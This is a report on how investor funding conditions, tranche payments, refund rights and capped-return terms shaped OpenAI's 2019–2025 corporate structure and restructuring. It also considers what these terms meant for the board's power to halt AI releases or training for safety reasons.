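# Funding conditioned on corporate restructuring at frontier AI developers

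## Background: how frontier AI developers are financed and governed

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These developers buy computing power on a scale few private companies have ever needed, and pay for much of it with outside investors' money. Some investors have agreed to pay in full only if the developer changes its legal structure. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which began as a charity and in 2025 took a large investment on such terms from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor.

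Investors in young companies routinely attach conditions to their money. The practice matters more at OpenAI because a charity controlled its business. *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) reported that the charity's tax filings described its aim as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A board with that aim can in principle refuse to release a product, or stop work on one, when a commercial board would go ahead. This raises the question of whether an investor's terms can weaken such a board.

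### Why developers keep raising money

OpenAI took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing, with infrastructure and staff making up the rest. Revenue beat the company's target of $10 billion. Revenue growth alone does not close such a gap, because a developer pays to train the next model before that model earns anything. Friedland (2024), in the newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put OpenAI's projected 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and its expected loss at about $5 billion.

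So OpenAI has repeatedly returned to investors, for larger amounts each time until very recently. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. The round eventually closed at $122 billion. By November the company was raising money again. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported a first instalment of $11 billion, out of an original target of up to $30 billion, at a valuation below the $1.5 trillion OpenAI had first sought. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, linked the need for money to the company's infrastructure plans and its wish for a cushion in case its stock market listing is delayed.

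Losses do not fully explain why developers raise money. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's listing prospectus that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, its revenue was $11.6 billion and its computing costs were $5.6 billion. The prospectus also showed an $80 billion loss for the half-year, but nearly all of that was a non-cash change in the accounting value of convertible notes. Anthropic still raised $65 billion in May and then a record $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (CBS News, 2026).

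A developer can run a cash surplus and still depend on investors, because it has to sign for data centres before it knows what customers will pay for the models that run in them, and somebody has to bear that risk. Tully counted seven Anthropic contracts for computing capacity, worth $630 billion in total. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, so it owes roughly $441 billion whether or not it uses the machines.

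### Why investors pay in instalments

An investor who commits a large sum often pays it in instalments, called *tranches*. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied contracts from 1986 to 1999 for 213 venture capital investments in 119 young American companies. The investors committed a median of $4.5 million per round and paid a median of $3.6 million when the round closed. They paid the rest later, in some cases only if the company reached a performance milestone. The amounts are small by today's standards, but investors in frontier developers use the same structure.

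*Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* describes staged financing as investing only enough to carry the entrepreneur to the next milestone. By then everyone knows more about whether the project works, and the investor can decline to continue. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, add that the founder is the wrong person to make this decision, because founders are usually happy to continue with other people's money while any chance of success remains. Investors would be expected to monitor a company more closely when its value is hard to inspect. Consistent with this, Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, found in a sample of 794 firms that monitoring was more frequent in industries with heavy research spending and few tangible assets.

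Staging also has a drawback, which economists call the hold-up problem. Once the company has spent the first instalment and needs the second, the investor can demand better terms. Fluck and colleagues built a numerical model of a venture that needs money at two dates. When a single investor could dictate terms at the second date, the founder expected this and worked less hard, and over a wide range of assumptions both sides did better if the investor paid everything at the start. When new investors competed to join at the second date, the problem eased, and staging always produced more value than paying up front.

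That model concerns a founder's effort, not charitable missions, so it applies here only as an account of where bargaining power comes from. On that account, an investor's leverage over a developer depends heavily on whether the developer could get the money elsewhere, and on what terms. Kaplan and Stromberg distinguish the release of a promised instalment, for which the parties have already agreed a price, from a new round, for which they still have to agree one. A developer that forfeits an instalment may well find another investor, but it does not know beforehand what that investor will ask for.

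### Funding conditions and refund rights: an invented example

Suppose a charity controls a small AI company, and an investor agrees to put in $10 million, with $4 million due at signing and $6 million a year later. The investor owes the $6 million only if the company has by then exchanged its existing ownership claims for ordinary shares. The exchange is a *funding condition*, an event that must happen before an investor has to pay, or that lets the investor reduce or reclaim the money if it doesn't happen.

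If the company misses the date, the investor can withhold the $6 million, pay only $1 million of it, or still pay the full amount. A missed condition frees the investor from an obligation but doesn't forbid the payment, so the two sides may negotiate a waiver.

A *refund right* applies to money the company has already received. Suppose the investor may also demand the first $4 million back, or have it treated as a loan, if the exchange has not happened by the deadline. By then the company has spent $3 million on chips and salaries and has $1 million in the bank. Missing the deadline would already leave it without the $6 million it was counting on. Because of the refund right, it would also have to find another $3 million to repay the investor, or carry a $4 million debt.

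The investor in this example has no vote. But the exchange needs the consent of the charity's board, which has to decide with the whole $10 million at stake.

A *recapitalization* is the exchange of old ownership claims for new ones. *Restructuring* is a broader term for any change to a developer's legal form, ownership claims or governing bodies.

### Profits and control can part company

*Cash-flow rights* are rights to a share of profits or of the proceeds of a sale. *Control rights* are rights to appoint or remove directors, or to approve or block decisions. In an ordinary company, the same people usually hold both, since each share carries a vote and a portion of the profits, but the two can be separated.

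Suppose a charity owns all 100 shares of a company, and the company issues 100 new non-voting shares to investors with equal rights to profits. The charity's share of the profits falls to half, but it still appoints every director. If the company instead issues no new shares and the charity agrees to let a lender choose three of the five directors, the charity keeps all the profit but loses control of the board.

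Kaplan and Stromberg found that real contracts separate control from rights to profits, and often make the division depend on the company's results. Investors generally obtained full control if the company did badly, but if it did very well, they kept their share of the profits and gave up most of their control. Investors who held a majority of the votes and board seats were also more likely to release funds only when the company met milestones, so conditions on funding tended to accompany control rather than replace it.

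For OpenAI, this means that who gets the profits does not determine who is in charge. From 2019 its investors had a contractual cap on their returns, and removing such a cap changes cash-flow rights but not board seats. In practice, though, shareholders without votes have some influence over a company's decisions if they are expected to provide its later funding. Fluck and colleagues point out that when existing investors decline to join a later round, other investors take it as a bad sign and probably stay away too.

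### What a charity's board owes, and what a PBC's board owes

A charity has no owners. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its purpose. Lorman (2018), a training text on nonprofit law, lists three of these duties: care, loyalty, and obedience. Obedience means that directors must act within the charity's purposes and see that it pursues its mission. State attorneys general enforce these duties. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA who has studied OpenAI, told Beaty that when a charity is in business with investors who want something else, the charitable purpose must always take priority. Charitable assets must also stay in the charitable sector, so a charity that transfers assets to a for-profit company may have to receive their fair market value in return. Some experts would apply the same requirement when a charity gives up control.

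None of this obliges a board to refuse money. *A Guide to Minnesota's Charities Laws* tells directors to give the charity undivided loyalty and to help it obtain adequate resources for its mission. (Minnesota's law does not govern OpenAI, whose charity is a Delaware corporation working in California, but the two duties would be in tension anywhere.) A board can argue in good faith that accepting an investor's condition serves the mission, because a laboratory without computing power cannot pursue it. The duty of loyalty is strict in principle, but regulators probably apply it much more loosely and may not examine such an argument closely. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Beaty that regulators care most about how a board reached its decision, and often defer to it if no member stood to gain personally.

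A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) describes this as a statutory obligation. Unlike a charity's directors, a PBC's directors do not have to put the mission first.

### OpenAI in dates

OpenAI now uses both forms, with a PBC running the business and a charity above it. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. In this report, "the nonprofit" means this charity under either name.

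- **2015:** OpenAI starts as a charity.
- **2019:** The nonprofit creates a "capped-profit" subsidiary to raise money for research, and the partnership with Microsoft begins.
- **November 2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehires him.
- **October 2024:** OpenAI raises $6.6 billion and, as Friedland reported, tells the investors that it will restructure within two years.
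- **2025:** SoftBank leads a new round, with part of its money conditional on a restructuring.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes its recapitalization, which leaves Microsoft with 27%, according to the BBC's *OpenAI completes shift to becoming for-profit*.
- **June 2026:** OpenAI files confidential papers for a stock market listing, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported.

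The board used the strongest control right it had over a chief executive when it dismissed Altman, but that right was not enough to make the decision last, and the board reversed it within days.

### Three kinds of halt

A *halt* is a stop a developer makes for safety reasons. It can take three forms, which differ greatly in cost.

In a *withheld release*, the developer trains a model and does not put it on the market. It gives up the revenue from that model for the time being, but it can use its computers and staff for other work.

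In a *training pause of limited length*, the developer stops training for a set period but still has to pay many of its bills. Anthropic's computing costs in the second quarter of 2026 were about $62 million a day, or roughly $860 million over two weeks. A two-week pause would waste at most that much, and probably well under it, because much of the capacity serves paying customers and would continue to.

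Investors have put in money because they expected better models and rising sales. A developer in an *open-ended stop*, which has no end date, can no longer say when either will come.

A funding condition can affect all of these even if the contract doesn't mention safety. If a tranche of funding depends on launching a product by a certain date, the developer may forfeit the money by withholding the release, which gives the people who can order a halt more reason not to. If the tranche depends on a restructuring, a halt may not forfeit any money under the contract, but the restructuring may change who can order a halt or whom they answer to.

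## Return caps: investment terms that put the mission first

The funding conditions described so far bind the company, but in March 2019 OpenAI announced terms that bound its investors (OpenAI, 2019). Anyone who wanted a share of its profits had to accept a cap on their returns and agree that the company might put its mission ahead of their money. OpenAI announced the terms together with a new company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees held interests in it, and the nonprofit controlled it. OpenAI called the arrangement "capped-profit" and said it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the money it needed and still serve the mission.

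### The payout rule

A *return cap* is a contractual ceiling on what an investor can ever receive, stated as a multiple of the sum invested. Under OpenAI's rule, an investor collects a share of the profits until the total reaches the cap, and the nonprofit gets anything beyond it:

investor's payout = the smaller of (profit share) and (cap × investment)

Here "profit share" means the investor's portion of all the profits OpenAI has ever paid out. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so in an example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who put in $10 million would stop receiving money after $1 billion.

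Suppose this investor is entitled to 1% of the profits (an invented figure). By the time OpenAI has paid out a total of $40 billion, the investor has received $400 million. At $100 billion, the investor reaches $1 billion and the payments stop. At $500 billion, 1% would be $5 billion, but the investor has still received only $1 billion, and the other $4 billion has gone to the nonprofit.

The formula leaves out who gets paid first. An *economic waterfall* is the order in which a company pays its profits to claimants, and in OpenAI's, the nonprofit came mostly last. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a court filing on the terms after Microsoft's 2023 investment. Microsoft would take 49% of the profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received the full $261 billion due to them. If the remaining 98% all went towards that sum, the nonprofit would have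 collected only a little over $5 billion by the time the investors were paid in full. Its claim could be worth an enormous amount, but only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

(Lawyers for Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who sued the company, wrote that filing. They had an interest in making the terms look generous to Microsoft, though some of their figures can be checked, as described below.)

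### What else the investors signed

Besides capping returns if OpenAI succeeded, the investment terms addressed the possibility that investors would lose out. OpenAI's Charter states the principles by which it pursues its mission. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

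A later version of these terms appears in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was a company in the OpenAI group, and its members included employees. Under the agreement, the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. It could put all its cash flow into research without owing the members anything. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes similar language from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, by then the name of the capped-profit company. That agreement advised investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

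The Aestas agreement also barred members from withdrawing or selling an interest without the company's consent, and members who did withdraw had no right to have their interest bought back. This is nearly the opposite of a refund right, since members could not reclaim their money even if OpenAI stopped pursuing profit altogether.

The duty to the mission did more than warn investors about a risk. It changed what the people running the company owed to whom. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that included a former OpenAI employee and a law professor, explained how this worked in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI had used the operating agreement to replace the company's ordinary duties with the nonprofit's own, and the nonprofit had full control of management. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, so they could also enforce the mission in the business.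 The group was arguing against OpenAI's restructuring plans, and the full operating agreement was not public, but the passages it quoted match the Aestas text almost word for word.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, which expressly included decisions about payouts. A decision to halt would presumably have qualified too, since it could cost investors a great deal.

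The 2019 rule works only if the board knows who has a stake. Former director Helen Toner testified that the board discovered late that Sam Altman, as she understood it, personally owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. Altman sat on the board as an independent director, which was supposed to mean he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The fund was separate from the capped interests, so it may not have counted as a stake under the rule, but the rule was meant to keep that kind of interest out of such votes.

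### Microsoft's exception

Capped investors had no vote on how OpenAI was managed (Fortune, 2025), but Microsoft could block certain decisions. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 on the terms of Microsoft's first investment. Certain "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution, needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the total, so it could block any of these decisions alone.

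This is in tension with the March announcement, in which OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would be hard to prioritise. A few months later it apparently needed Microsoft's consent for such a merger. Microsoft might have agreed, but a promise to sacrifice investors' returns is worth less if the largest investor can refuse.

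### How a cap changes what investors want

Altman explained the purpose of the cap in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, published as *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*. He said he was nervous about an incentive for unlimited profit, "where more is always better", and thought it especially dangerous in a company building very powerful AI.

An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further profit. Even before then, the cap can make gambling less attractive. Suppose OpenAI can choose between a cautious plan and a rushed launch. Under the cautious plan, the profit share of the investor with the $1 billion ceiling will be $800 million. The rushed launch has an even chance of producing a share of $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the launch is worth $1.5 billion on average, and the investor would probably want it. With the cap, the good outcome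 pays only $1 billion, so the launch is worth $500 million on average and the cautious plan is better for the investor.

If all the profit shares were instead a tenth as large, the choice would be between $80 million and an even chance of $300 million or nothing. Neither outcome comes near the cap, so the launch has an expected value of $150 million with or without it, and the investor has the same reason to favour the launch as any ordinary shareholder. A cap makes investors more cautious only if they expect to get fairly close to it. In OpenAI's early years, when it had few products and little revenue, the cap probably did very little to restrain anyone.

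Microsoft's behaviour fits this. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman told her hitting it was important to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. In January 2023, Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, when to start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best.

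The cap also did not limit what Microsoft could earn by selling cloud computing to OpenAI. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An investor that is also a supplier can therefore reach its cap and still want the company to grow as fast as possible.

### Would caps this high ever bind?

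Many people doubted the cap in 2019. TechCrunch reported concern that the structure was limited in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved much the same. In the same July email, Hood wrote that Microsoft's cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Altman took the opposite view in the Klein interview, calling the cap "somewhat trivial to hit" for a company that had built powerful AI.

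OpenAI's later valuations allow a rough test. The table shows the most that some OpenAI investors could have received. Microsoft's multiples come from the filing that Heath quotes, and the first-round sums come from The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*.

| Investor | Invested | Cap | Maximum payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures, first round | $50 million | 100x | $5 billion |
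| University of Michigan, first round | $20 million | 100x | $2 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20x | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | 6x | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | 6x, rising | $60 billion at first |

Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, got 5% of OpenAI for its $50 million, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so an undiluted 5% would be worth about $43 billion, more than eight times the $5 billion cap. Later funding rounds must have shrunk the stake, but it would still be worth more than the cap unless it had fallen below 0.6%. The cap might therefore well have cost Khosla money if it were still in force.

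An exhibit from the Musk trial lists a "target redemption" amount of $2 billion for the University of Michigan. The Next Web took this to be the stake's current value, while The EduLedger noted that the figure might be a placeholder and that the real return could be higher. The amount is exactly 100 times the university's $20 million investment, so the exhibit most likely just records the cap.

Microsoft's three maximums add up to $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported the same figure, citing Microsoft planning documents from early 2023. The match is good evidence that the multiples in the filing are right, even though Musk's lawyers wrote it. It also suggests that Microsoft aimed to reach all three caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that OpenAI removed the caps in its October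 2025 recapitalization. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion afterward.

These comparisons are imperfect because a valuation reflects the profits buyers expect over many years, averaged over good and bad outcomes, while the caps applied to money that OpenAI actually distributed. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025, so it is very unlikely that any investor ever received enough cash to reach a cap. On balance, though, the critics of 2019 seem to have been wrong about the first round. A cap of 100 times the investment looked meaningless for a research laboratory with about 100 staff, but within seven years it was low enough to matter to anyone pricing the shares.

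### How the terms loosened

The 100x cap often attributed to OpenAI applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, and according to the filing that Heath quotes, it did so at Microsoft's request.

The multiples fell at first. When Klein mentioned the 100x cap in 2021, Altman replied that it had come down every time OpenAI raised more money and was in "single digits now". This is consistent with the 6x cap on Microsoft's investment that March. He must have meant the cap for new money, because the Michigan exhibit indicates that first-round investors kept their 100x cap.

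Investors as a group could collect more under a lower multiple if they put in enough money. A 6x cap on $10 billion allows $60 billion in returns, twelve times the $5 billion allowed by a 100x cap on $50 million. Each large round added to the total that investors could collect before most of the profits reached the nonprofit.

The Economist reported in *Non-profit motives* (2023) that investors' profits were capped at 100 times their investment, but that because of a rule change "this cap will rise by 20% a year starting in 2025".

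The more natural reading of "20% a year" is that each increase in OpenAI's cap builds on the previous one, but it could also mean that OpenAI adds 20% of the original cap each year. After ten increases, a cap of 100 would reach about 619 under the first reading and 300 under the second.

It is also unclear whose cap would rise. The Economist's sentence seems to cover investors in general. The filing gives the same rate but applies it only to Microsoft's 2023 investment, whose cap started at $60 billion. The passage Heath quotes gives no starting date. Ten compounded increases would raise that cap to about $372 billion. The two accounts make it fairly likely that a 20% increase existed, but how many investors had it remains uncertain.

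Compounding the cap could greatly reduce what the nonprofit receives. In the earlier example, OpenAI had paid out $500 billion and the nonprofit received $4 billion of the investor's $5 billion share. If the cap had compounded for ten years before payments began, it would be about $6.2 billion, so the investor would keep the full $5 billion and the nonprofit would get none of it.

A rising cap also reduces how much investors lose from delay. Under a fixed cap, an investor who expects to reach it loses by waiting, because $1 billion in ten years is worth less than $1 billion now. If the cap grows by 20% a year, that investor loses much less by waiting and may even gain. This could make investors more patient about a long pause, but the nonprofit would receive less of the eventual profit, since more of it would fall below the cap.

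OpenAI could revise its investment terms if the right investors agreed, although Altman had told Klein that "the ink is dry" on how the public would share in the company's wealth once investors had reached their thresholds. Microsoft's claim on future profits lowered the value of newer investors' shares, and as OpenAI prepared to raise money in 2024, some of them hoped Microsoft would give up part of that claim. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that Microsoft could veto any change to those rights and didn't want one as part of that round.

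### What the terms allowed in a halt

If the nonprofit's board had decided under these terms that a finished model was too dangerous to release, investors would have lost revenue but had very weak grounds for complaint. They had signed agreements that put the Charter first, and the company had no obligation to make a profit. The same goes for a training pause of limited length. Investors had accepted even the risk of an open-ended stop, since the Aestas agreement allowed for the possibility that the company would never make a profit. Directors with a stake in the company could not have voted on the question if the board treated it as a conflict between investors and the mission.

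Microsoft's veto would probably not have applied either, because the decisions GeekWire lists as subject to it do not include withholding a model or pausing training. The veto would have mattered if the board had wanted to merge OpenAI into another organisation or dissolve it.

The investors had accepted in advance that they might lose the money they had already put in, but they had not agreed to put in more. A board that ordered a long halt could keep the first billion dollars without wronging them and still run out of money, because the next investment depended on whether Microsoft or another investor still wanted to make it.

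## Conditions that required a restructuring: OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds

By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI needed several billion dollars more, and the new investors wanted the caps on investor returns removed. The company raised $6.6 billion that October and agreed to raise up to $40 billion the following March. Part of the money in each round depended on a restructuring.

The contracts for the 2024 and 2025 rounds are not public. SoftBank announced the main terms of the 2025 contract. Public information about the 2024 contract comes from journalists and their sources, who describe the penalty for missing the restructuring deadline in several different ways.

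### October 2024: two years to restructure

Less than three weeks before the first round closed, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) reported that the money would come as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when an agreed event happens. The event here was a change in OpenAI's structure that included removing the cap on returns.

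The final valuation was $157 billion, including the $6.6 billion in new money. That investment would buy about 4.2% of the company at that price, which is consistent with the "more than 4 percent" in heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*.

Hu's *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* reports that the deal required OpenAI to become a for-profit that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled and to remove the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI had two years, until October 2026, to make both changes.

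Reports of what would happen if OpenAI missed that deadline varied:

- Investors could ask for their money back, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).
- They could reclaim their capital or renegotiate the valuation, according to Hu.
- The money would convert to debt, according to the New York Times, which had seen documents and whose report The Peak summarised.
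- OpenAI would have to repay the $6.6 billion plus 9% interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*.

"Money back" and "debt" may describe the same clause. A convertible note that never converts is still a loan, which the borrower must repay with interest. The 9% figure supports this reading, because shareholders do not normally earn interest.

The reports leave the repayment date unclear. Two years of interest at 9% would bring the debt to about $7.8 billion. If investors could demand that sum at the deadline, OpenAI would have had to pay it in October 2026. If the notes became a loan with a later repayment date, OpenAI would have owed the same amount but had time to refinance. The New York Times account probably deserves the most weight because its reporters had seen documents, but The Peak's one-line summary gives no repayment date.

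Renegotiating the valuation would have required OpenAI to give up more shares rather than cash. At a valuation of $100 billion, for example, the same $6.6 billion would have bought 6.6% of the company instead of 4.2%, at the expense of everyone else with a claim on it, including the nonprofit. This was arguably a more realistic threat than a demand for repayment. OpenAI was losing over $5 billion a year, enough to use up $6.6 billion in about 16 months, so it would most likely have spent the money by the deadline. Investors who demanded cash might then have had to take more shares instead.

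### SoftBank's two closings

The second contract came six months later and set an earlier deadline. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement of March 31, 2025 to invest up to $40 billion. SoftBank planned to invest up to $30 billion itself and to *syndicate* $10 billion, or pass it on to co-investors.

SoftBank would pay in two tranches. The first, $10 billion in April 2025, did not require a restructuring. The second, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI met what SoftBank called the "Funding Conditions" by the end of 2025, and $10 billion if it did not.

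The deadline could move to early 2026 "in certain circumstances", which SoftBank did not specify. Fortune (2025) noted in April that the restructuring needed the agreement of both Microsoft and California's attorney general, so OpenAI could have needed the extra time even if it had done everything in its own power.

Both tranches used a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. Adding the full $40 billion gives the $300 billion reported in most headlines. Missing the deadline would therefore have left OpenAI with less cash but, under the announced terms, would not have lowered SoftBank's purchase price. The 2024 investors, by contrast, could reportedly renegotiate their price.

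### A condition about profits, not control

SoftBank's stated condition was that OpenAI Global, the capped-profit company, complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". OpenAI therefore had to replace the capped claims with ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns and pay holders in proportion to the shares they own.

That is a change to cash-flow rights. The terms listed in SoftBank's announcement did not require the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., to give up any control rights, such as its power to appoint directors. In the same document, SoftBank identified OpenAI, Inc. as "the controlling entity of OpenAI Global".

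OpenAI Global was already a for-profit company, and SoftBank called it one in the sentence that set out the condition. Most press coverage, however, described a different condition, that OpenAI had to become a for-profit company. Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* reported that it had to do so by the end of the year. CNBC's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* (2025) referred to an "independent for-profit company". Fortune cited SoftBank's disclosure but still wrote that OpenAI had to "restructure into a for-profit entity".

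The confusion is understandable because OpenAI then planned to change both things at once. Transformer traces reports of a plan to remove the nonprofit board's control to September 2024. *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025) cited a source who said the restructuring would make the for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit. A reporter who heard that the money depended on "the restructuring" would naturally have taken this to mean the whole plan.

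The announcement is only a summary, and the contract may contain more. SoftBank used the plural, "Funding Conditions", for what it described as a single event. SoftBank's later decision to pay in full while the nonprofit remained in control is better evidence. *Advising Visionaries on the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by SoftBank's law firm Morrison Foerster, likewise says that the size of the round depended on OpenAI "completing a recapitalization by the end of 2025". SoftBank could in theory have waived a further condition about control, but it is simpler to suppose that no such condition existed.

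### What SoftBank bought

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares. OpenAI Global had none to sell, because its investors held capped claims on profits instead of stock. Morrison Foerster says the parties therefore negotiated a custom instrument, the *convertible interest right*.

Once OpenAI met the Funding Conditions, the right could convert into preferred shares in a new company. If that company later went public, the preferred shares would automatically convert into common stock. SoftBank did not disclose what would happen to the right if the recapitalization never took place, so it is hard to say what the first $10 billion would have been worth in that case.

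The preferred shares carried a *1x liquidation preference*. If the company is sold or wound up, the holder can take back the sum it invested before common shareholders receive anything. Usually, the holder can instead convert to common stock and take a proportional share if that pays more.

Suppose the investors in this round put in the full $40 billion and own 40/300 of the company, or about 13.3%. If a buyer pays $100 billion for OpenAI, their proportional share is $13.3 billion. The preference entitles them to $40 billion, so they use it. If the buyer pays $600 billion, the proportional share is $80 billion and they convert. They are indifferent at $300 billion, the valuation at which they invested. (This ignores later share issues and any other investors with a preference of their own.)

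These terms reverse those of 2019. Returns on SoftBank's shares would have no cap, and SoftBank would be paid before common shareholders in a liquidation. That preference would be worthless if nothing were left to distribute, and it would end when the company went public.

### The money under each outcome

| Outcome | First closing | Second closing | Total for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | $10 billion | up to $30 billion | up to $40 billion |
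| Conditions missed, co-investors add nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Conditions missed, co-investors add $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |

News outlets disagreed about the size of the possible cut. Reuters reported that SoftBank could reduce the round to $20 billion, and PYMNTS ran the headline *Half of OpenAI's Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*. CNBC's source said the round would fall only to $30 billion, with SoftBank contributing $20 billion instead of $30 billion and the other investors still contributing $10 billion.

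A clause about syndication accounts for most of the difference. Normally, each dollar from a co-investor reduced what SoftBank had to pay, but the agreement suspended that rule if the deadline was missed. In that case, SoftBank announced, syndicating $10 billion "will not reduce" its own $10 billion commitment, so any money from co-investors at the second closing would be additional. Without this exception, SoftBank could have passed its whole $10 billion second tranche to others and paid nothing in December.

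So $20 billion is the total SoftBank had committed to deliver, and $30 billion includes another $10 billion from co-investors. This fits Ghaffary's report, in which a source said that SoftBank could cut its contribution to $20 billion and that OpenAI could then look for other investors to add to it. Some of the confusion also arose because Reuters gave $20 billion as the size of the whole round, while CNBC and Ghaffary gave it as SoftBank's part.

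The match with CNBC's figures is not exact, because co-investors also funded part of the first closing. SoftBank's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2025) shows that they supplied $1.5 billion of the $10 billion on April 15 and that SoftBank could pass on up to $1 billion more within 90 days. SoftBank eventually did so, which reduced its own share to $7.5 billion. If the deadline had been missed, SoftBank would therefore have paid $17.5 billion in total, not $20 billion. If the $10 billion limit on syndication covered both closings together, co-investors could have added only $7.5 billion in December, for a round of $27.5 billion.

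For OpenAI, the condition therefore put between $10 billion and $20 billion at risk. The lower figure assumes that co-investors would still have chosen to invest if OpenAI had failed to restructure. CNBC's source expected them to invest, but SoftBank's announcement did not indicate that they were obliged to.

### Who holds the cash when the deadline passes

Unlike the 2024 penalty, SoftBank's condition was a withheld tranche. SoftBank and its co-investors would still have held the disputed $10 billion to $20 billion at the end of 2025, so SoftBank could pay less if OpenAI missed the date. SoftBank announced no right to reclaim the first $10 billion, and it owed the next $10 billion whether or not the recapitalization happened.

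In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI would have held the 2024 investors' $6.6 billion for two years. To use their refund right, those investors would have had to recover money from the company.

Each arrangement has a weakness for the investor. A refund right is worth only what the company can pay. An investor who withholds a tranche keeps the money but gives up the shares it would have bought, which can cost the investor more than it costs the company if the company's value has risen since the two sides agreed on the price.

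If OpenAI had missed both deadlines, it could have received $10 billion to $20 billion less than planned and then owed about $7.8 billion ten months later. Repaying a debt that has come due is much harder to postpone than building a data centre, which companies can often delay.

### Changing the plan without losing the money

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company still intended to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC and give everyone ordinary stock. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the new plan would let OpenAI keep the conditional funding if it met the deadlines. It also noted that PBCs don't cap investors' returns.

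The new plan clearly fit SoftBank's announced condition, which concerned only the waterfall. It less clearly fit the 2024 terms. If Hu's description was right, the 2024 investors had bargained for an end to the nonprofit's control, which the new plan would not deliver. The Information reported that OpenAI contended the PBC and the ordinary stock would satisfy its commitment to those investors.

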